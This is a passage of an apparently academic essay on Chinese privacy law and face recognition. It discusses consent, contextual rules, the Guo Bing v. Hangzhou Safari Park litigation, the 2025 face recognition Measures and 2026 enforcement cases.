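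When Lin comes home at 6 a.m., the gate sends a record of it to the property company so that the company can control entry, and most residents would expect that. If the company sells the record to a lender, the subject and the information are the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed. Contextual integrity therefore explains why joining records can wrong someone even when every record is accurate and none was secret.

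Hu's 2018 article uses the same Chinese word, 场景, in a different sense, to mean the basic unit of architecture, a space that a company builds to provide a service. It may be a screen in an app or a physical place the company has fitted with sensors and cameras. One of his examples is a shop with networked cameras. He asks whether the owner must tell customers who walk in that a livestream, or face recognition, has started.

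A context in Nissenbaum's sense has norms that people can hold a company to, while a 场景 in Hu's 2018 sense is something a company can redesign whenever it likes. Suppose the payment app adds a loan page and a clinic-booking page. Its designers may see one continuous service, but Lin regards borrowing and seeing a doctor as separate parts of life and would not expect one to affect the other. If the law took the app's boundaries as the context, the company could make almost any information flow count as appropriate by adding a page. Hu's grid and network may help because they direct attention to the connections between settings, which separate rules for each setting could miss.

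### Rules by context or common infrastructure

Ding Xiaodong (2020) argued for rules that vary by context in *个人信息的双重属性与行为主义规制*, published in the same journal a year before Hu's paper. Ding would have the law protect the interests of the person concerned by setting reasonable limits on collection and use in each context, and calls this a Chinese path beyond the European and American models. Ding rejects treating personal information as the object of a fundamental right, because this neglects its public side and the need for it to circulate. Ding also rejects the opposite view, that people are free to obtain and use it as part of free speech, because this neglects the interests of the person concerned.

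In Lin's case, a court would judge what the property company did with the gate log without first deciding who owns it. The approach is flexible, but a company may not know in advance what a court will find reasonable, and Lin may not know she has anything to complain about. Ding's proposal also deals with conduct, whereas Hu is more interested in the institution that makes the conduct possible. A judge could approve each exchange of data separately and still leave one organisation able to link all the data.

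Huang Yinxu (2025), in *端侧人工智能时代的人脸识别技术治理转型*, also wants rules that fit the setting, but would give face recognition a larger role. Huang thinks its use as a security tool has spread too far, and that the burden of governing this use now outweighs the benefits. Huang sees the technology's particular value in connecting a physical person with a digital identity, so the law should treat it as digital infrastructure and match risks to benefits in each setting, with necessity as a central test. This is close to Hu's description of a scan that opens an account. But infrastructure is useful because many settings share it, and that sharing also makes records easy to join. Matching faces on people's own devices would reduce the number of central face databases, but it would not stop Lin's shop and payment app from comparing phone numbers.

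Other scholars doubt that context-based rules are enough. *人脸识别技术应用的分层治理理论与制度进路* (2024) starts from face recognition's ability to monitor people across all settings, and proposes separate controls for the application, the system, the technology and the information. Yu Chengfeng (2023), in *数字时代隐私权的社会理论重构*, counts context as one of six approaches that privacy law should combine, alongside markets, regulation of organisations, risk governance, network institutions and public deliberation. In Lin's case, separate rules for the gate and the shop would not cover the passing of data between them, which would need a third rule.

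## What consent can and cannot control

Chinese law often lets a business scan people's faces if it tells them what it will do and they agree. Hu thinks this informed consent rule gives people much less power than it seems to. The abstract of his 2021 article does not mention consent, so this argument comes from his 2018 article on architecture and his 2024 interview.

### A notice at the entrance

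Hardly anyone reads a user agreement before using a service, and the agreement treats use as acceptance. Hu points out in his 2018 article that skipping the text makes almost no difference to how well the service works. He takes this as a sign that the text is not mainly there to obtain consent, and compares it to a notice an owner posts at the entrance.

Hu thinks it matters little whether the text is legally a contract or a notice, since a court can strike out an unfair term in either. He objects more to the usual remedy of demanding more disclosure, which assumes that consumers will weigh the terms rationally. Agreements then get longer and more intrusive, but users still have to accept everything or leave, and they accept because they cannot judge what the terms mean for them. Ordinary language also cannot describe everything a system does, so courts have to interpret the text when a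 dispute arises.

Suppose a sports club replaces a one-page notice about its face scanner with twenty pages. A member who reads them all learns that the scanner's supplier keeps a copy of her face template. But if the scanner is the only way in, all she can do is leave the club.

Hu still sees a use for disclosure, which can show people where a system begins and ends so that they know what to expect. Where disclosure cannot do this, he would give users enough technical control to act for themselves. He cares whether people can really choose within the design, and he sorts systems into four grades by how much control they allow. The face-scanning examples below are not his.

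| Grade | What the user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use the system as it is, because it serves as infrastructure. The company explains how to operate it, and the technical details are a matter for regulators | A station that admits passengers only through face gates |
| 2 | Accept the system or leave. The company can disclose basic technical information so that users or their representatives can judge its effects | A club with a face scanner at its only entrance and a notice explaining it |
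| 3 | Change some settings where the company allows it, and take responsibility for some of those choices | A club that lets members choose between a face scan and a card |
| 4 | Change even basic settings without the company's permission, or design a personal version | A club that has to accept whatever secure credential a member brings |

A member might tick the same consent box at any of these clubs, but in grade 2 ticking it does not change how she gets in. Hu notes that letting users override the defaults also raises companies' costs, because the companies must do more to assist and monitor them.

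Hu says that in cases like the shop with networked cameras, the law tends to protect existing contractual rights, and people first treat the dispute as a question of informed consent. This is an odd fit for a shop, because the owner may have a contract with the camera company, but a customer who comes in to look at shoes has agreed to nothing. With a sign on the door, she would know about the camera and could shop elsewhere, which is grade 2 again.

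In the 2024 interview, Hu goes further and calls it "not very realistic" to think that individuals can control all the information about themselves. Both platforms that profit from people's behaviour and public services that support the market depend on pooling information. He accepts that agreements explain opaque systems badly, but infers from this that most people may not care much how others use particular kinds of identity information, so long as that use helps them reach their goals.

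That inference is weak. People who can only accept the terms or leave have little reason to read them, however much they care, which was Hu's own point in 2018. The 2020 public survey also suggests that many people do care. Hu's practical conclusion is that society needs public identity services where the burden on individuals is too great. This conclusion does not depend on the inference, because even someone who cares a great deal cannot check what fifty companies do with her template.

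### Guo Bing and the safari park

Guo Bing, a law professor who specialises in data protection, bought an annual pass for two to Hangzhou Safari Park in April 2019. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, recounts that Guo paid 1,360 yuan and gave the park his and his wife's names, identity card numbers, photographs and fingerprints. In July the park texted pass holders about activating face recognition. In October it shut down the fingerprint gates and told people who had not registered their faces that they could not enter normally.

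Guo sued on 28 October. He wanted the court to declare the compulsory use of fingerprints and faces invalid, and to order the park to delete his data and compensate him.

In November 2020 the Fuyang District People's Court awarded Guo 1,038 yuan, made up of 678 yuan for the lost benefit of the contract and 360 yuan for travel. It also ordered the park to delete his facial data, including the photograph, and rejected his other claims. Both sides appealed. In April 2021 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld these orders and ordered the park to delete his fingerprints as well. Guo applied for a retrial, which the Zhejiang High People's Court refused.

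Both courts decided the case largely by asking what Guo had agreed to. They held that he had validly consented to giving his fingerprints, because the park had displayed the requirement prominently and he had bought the pass and used the gates several times. They treated the messages and notices about face scanning as an attempt to change the contract. Guo had not accepted the change, so the park was in breach.

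But the same reasoning stopped Guo from challenging the face requirement itself. The courts said he had no direct legal interest in having it declared invalid, because it had never become part of his contract. By refusing, he obtained some money and the deletion of his data, but the park could keep scanning everyone else's faces.

The courts also thought Guo had a choice, because he could have bought single tickets at 220 yuan each. If a ticket admits one person, a couple would have spent more than the price of the pass by their fourth visit. Lao argues that the two options were not equivalent and that the lower price of the pass was not a payment for biometric data. The park needed to identify pass holders only because the pass was personal, so it should have accepted any reliable proof of identity.

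### Lao's case against the courts

Lao thinks the judgments favoured industry at almost every step. The park's notices left out the risks of giving up biometric data, but the courts treated Guo's cooperation as informed consent. They ordered deletion but ignored his request for a third party to witness it. They also expected him to prove that the park had mishandled his data, but she thinks the park should have had to prove that it had kept the data safe.

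The law already required necessity as well as consent, and Lao's criticism about necessity does not depend on consent. The courts accepted that biometric checks were accurate and convenient. She replies that staff could have compared pass holders with their identity documents, and that slightly faster entry did not justify the risk of leaks and abuse.

Lee and Zhou read the appeal ruling more favourably, stressing that the court recognised facial data as more sensitive than most personal information and subjected its use to closer scrutiny. China Central Television, working with the Supreme People's Court, later featured the case as one of the ten most important of 2021. The appeal court said that the park's plan to reuse the photographs went beyond their original purpose and endangered Guo's interests. However, its orders only added the fingerprints to what the park had to delete, and it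 still treated the case as a breach of contract. Lao's reading of what the ruling changed therefore seems better. She also doubts that many people would go through three courts for 1,038 yuan.

Lao thinks developers build their own aims and interests into a technology, usually at a stage when the public has no say. She therefore rejects the common defence that face recognition is neutral, like a kitchen knife that can do good or harm depending on who holds it. In her view, companies gained commercially from face recognition and governments gained administrative control, while the people whose faces they scanned carried much of the risk. She wants the law to prohibit face recognition in principle and allow exceptions. This is stricter than her approach to self-driving cars, which she would allow if they follow the rules.

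Lao does not discuss Hu, but this part of her argument is close to his view of architecture. Both hold that a design distributes power before anyone clicks "agree". They disagree about the remedy. Lao wants courts to insist on fuller warnings before they accept consent, while Hu expects fuller warnings to produce longer agreements that people still do not read. Her necessity test avoids his objection because a judge can apply it without asking what the visitor read.

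Lao also campaigned against face recognition in the Beijing metro. Lee and Zhou report that the operator delayed its plan for nearly two years, then introduced a voluntary scheme at several stations in 2022. Passengers who registered their real names and faces received an express pass. The city government said the facial data was also linked to vaccination and test results, and in May 2022 it announced a link to the health code. Passengers who had already signed up for quicker security checks could hardly have considered the health code link when they agreed.

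### How later rules changed consent

Three sets of rules now cover a case like Guo's. The Supreme People's Court's provisions on face recognition, which guide judges in civil cases, took effect on 1 August 2021, and the Personal Information Protection Law followed on 1 November. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security later issued the face recognition Measures, which are dated 13 March 2025 and took effect on 1 June that year.

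The court's provisions set out when judges should disregard consent. According to CMS's *Chinese Supreme Court issues interpretation enhancing face information protection in civil cases* (2021), a business cannot rely on consent if it refused to serve people who would not provide facial data, unless the service needs that data. Nor can it rely on consent that it bundled with other permissions or obtained by force. The Personal Information Protection Law also requires a business relying on consent to process sensitive information, such as facial data, to obtain that consent separately and explain why the processing is necessary and how it affects the person.

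Under the 2025 Measures, consent must also be voluntary and explicit, and people must have a convenient way to withdraw it. Withdrawing consent does not affect what the business did with the data beforehand.

These rules partly answer Hu's complaint that people must accept every term or leave. If a club must ask about the face scan separately, a member can refuse it and accept the other terms. But she may treat the separate request as a formality. *人脸信息安全保护有了新办法* (2025), a *People's Daily* report on the Measures, quotes the law professor Zhang Yong as saying that people often lack the knowledge to judge the risks of data collection and that some agree casually.

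Consent can also remove a protection in the Measures. The operator must keep facial data inside the recognition device and may not send it over the internet unless the person gives separate consent or a law or administrative regulation allows it. By ticking the box, the member could therefore let the club send her template from its gate to a distant server, where she has even less chance of knowing what happens to it.

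### Rules that do not depend on consent

Other duties apply regardless of consent. The Personal Information Protection Law limits collection to the minimum needed for the purpose and requires organisations to use the method that least affects people's rights and interests. The Measures require a specific purpose and sufficient necessity for processing facial data. Operators must assess the effects in advance, keep the assessment for at least three years and protect their systems against intrusion. They may not put face recognition devices in hotel rooms, public toilets, bathhouses or changing rooms.

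Under the Measures, Hu's shop now needs more than a sign on the door. A business may install face recognition equipment in a public place only where public security requires it, and it must also put up a clear sign. Article 26 of the Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for cameras and identification equipment. HexCode (2026) explains in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* that a business needs separate consent to use the images for anything else. On this reading, a customer's consent may permit a further use of her image, but it does not justify installing the equipment.

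The duty to offer an alternative comes closest to what Hu wanted in 2018. Under Article 10 of the Measures, an organisation may not make face recognition the only way to verify people if another method would serve the same purpose. It must offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to anyone who refuses face recognition. This duty would have met much of Guo's complaint. In Hu's terms, it moves a gate from grade 2 to grade 3, and it gives people a real choice even if they never read the notice.

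How much this duty helps visitors depends on what counts as convenient, since a staffed desk open for two hours a day would not help many of them. The Measures also allow other national rules on identity verification to override the duty.

A similar rule already applied to housing estates. China Justice Observer's *SPC Imposes Stricter Limits on Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) explains that residents may refuse face scans at the gate and demand another way in, and that courts will support them. Residents can also ask a court to strike out standard terms that let a company keep and pass on their facial data indefinitely and irrevocably.

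An organisation that stores the facial data of 100,000 people must file details with the provincial cyberspace authority or a higher one within 30 working days. Regulators therefore learn about the largest collections, but an estate with 3,000 residents is far below the threshold. The Measures also exempt processing faces for research and for training algorithms. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the regulators changed their 2023 draft partly to avoid restricting the technology too much.

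Consent protects people least when the Personal Information Protection Law does not require it, such as when an organisation processes data to fulfil a legal duty. Lee and Zhou give the example of Hunan province, where local real-name rules require hotels to use a police system that collects guests' facial data at check-in. They think local governments could easily defend such schemes as a legal duty. The court's provisions also accept "public security" as a defence, and Lee and Zhou find no clear limit to that term.

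The law applies to state agencies, but Lee and Zhou point out that an agency that breaks it faces only administrative liability, while a private company may also face civil claims. The Measures encourage organisations to verify faces through state databases and the national online identity service. This may reduce the number of companies that store face data, but it does little for someone who objects to the state using it.

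### Enforcement in 2026

Two cases from September 2026 show that officials can act without waiting for someone like Guo to sue. In one, the Cyberspace Administration reported that a property company in Chongqing had installed more than ten cameras in its offices and stored over 5,000 records of customers' faces. The company used the records to identify customers and match them with estate agents and others for marketing. It had not properly informed customers or obtained their separate consent, so the local regulator ordered it to correct this, and warned and fined it. Even if every record belonged to a different person, the collection would still be only about a twentieth of the size that requires filing.

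HexCode called this the first publicly reported case directly involving Article 26 that its author had seen, nearly five years after the law took effect. Until then, a business could have concluded that ignoring the article carried little risk.

The other case closely resembles Guo's. In July 2026 police in Gansu province inspected an amusement park where visitors had to scan their faces to pass the gates and use the lockers. The police treated this as a failure to protect personal information, according to 央视新闻's *短信被利用、人脸信息乱采……公安部公布网络安全行政执法10起典型案例* (2026), a state television report. The problem was that visitors had no alternative, even if they had agreed to be scanned.

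Regulators were much more active in enforcing data rules in general. Xinhua's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026) counts more than 400 apps and software kits that regulators penalised in a campaign that began in April. But this count covers personal information of every kind, so it is little help in judging how often officials inspect face scanners.

### A right without full control

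Even if individuals cannot control all their information, they may still need rights over it. Zhu Zhen (2022), in *捍卫权利模式*, defends such rights against the argument that personal information is too public to belong to anyone. Zhu's main opponent is Gao Fuping, whose earlier work proposed replacing individual control with social control. On that view, the law should regulate how organisations use information instead of trying to give each person control over it, because many people can use the same information at once, and ordinary dealings and the economy depend on its circulation.

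Zhu accepts that full individual control is no longer possible. But a right doesn't have to mean exclusive control, and the public interest does not always count against the right. Society benefits from the free flow of information and the use of large data sets, but it also benefits when its members have some privacy. Zhu concludes that the law has to balance these interests, which limits the right but does not abolish it.

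Zhu then borrows an argument from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who imagined a world much like ours but without rights. People there might treat one another kindly, but nobody could demand good treatment as their due, and Feinberg thought being able to make such claims was essential to self-respect. Zhu sees a similar weakness in a law that merely commits the state to protecting personal information, because people must then wait for legislators to write duties and officials to enforce them. A right can also support new duties when technology creates a problem that legislators did not foresee.

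Zhu does not mention Hu, but the two agree about full control. Zhu expects most of the statute to consist of duties and prohibitions, with the right as a fallback. This fits Hu's doubts about consent, since a person can have a claim against a badly designed system without reading its terms. But Zhu's argument also bears on Hu's 2024 suggestion that people mostly care whether information helps them reach their goals. Someone may find a face gate convenient and still want the standing to object when its operator misuses the data.

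The courts in Guo's case dealt with his contract and denied him standing to challenge the face requirement itself. The 2021 provisions moved partway towards Zhu's position by giving residents a legal claim to another way into their homes. Visitors to an amusement park have weaker protection. Under the 2025 Measures, anyone can complain to the authorities, who must act promptly and report the outcome, but the Measures create no separate claim in court. Visitors who want another way in may have to rely on the general law, as Guo did, or wait for an inspection like the one in Gansu.
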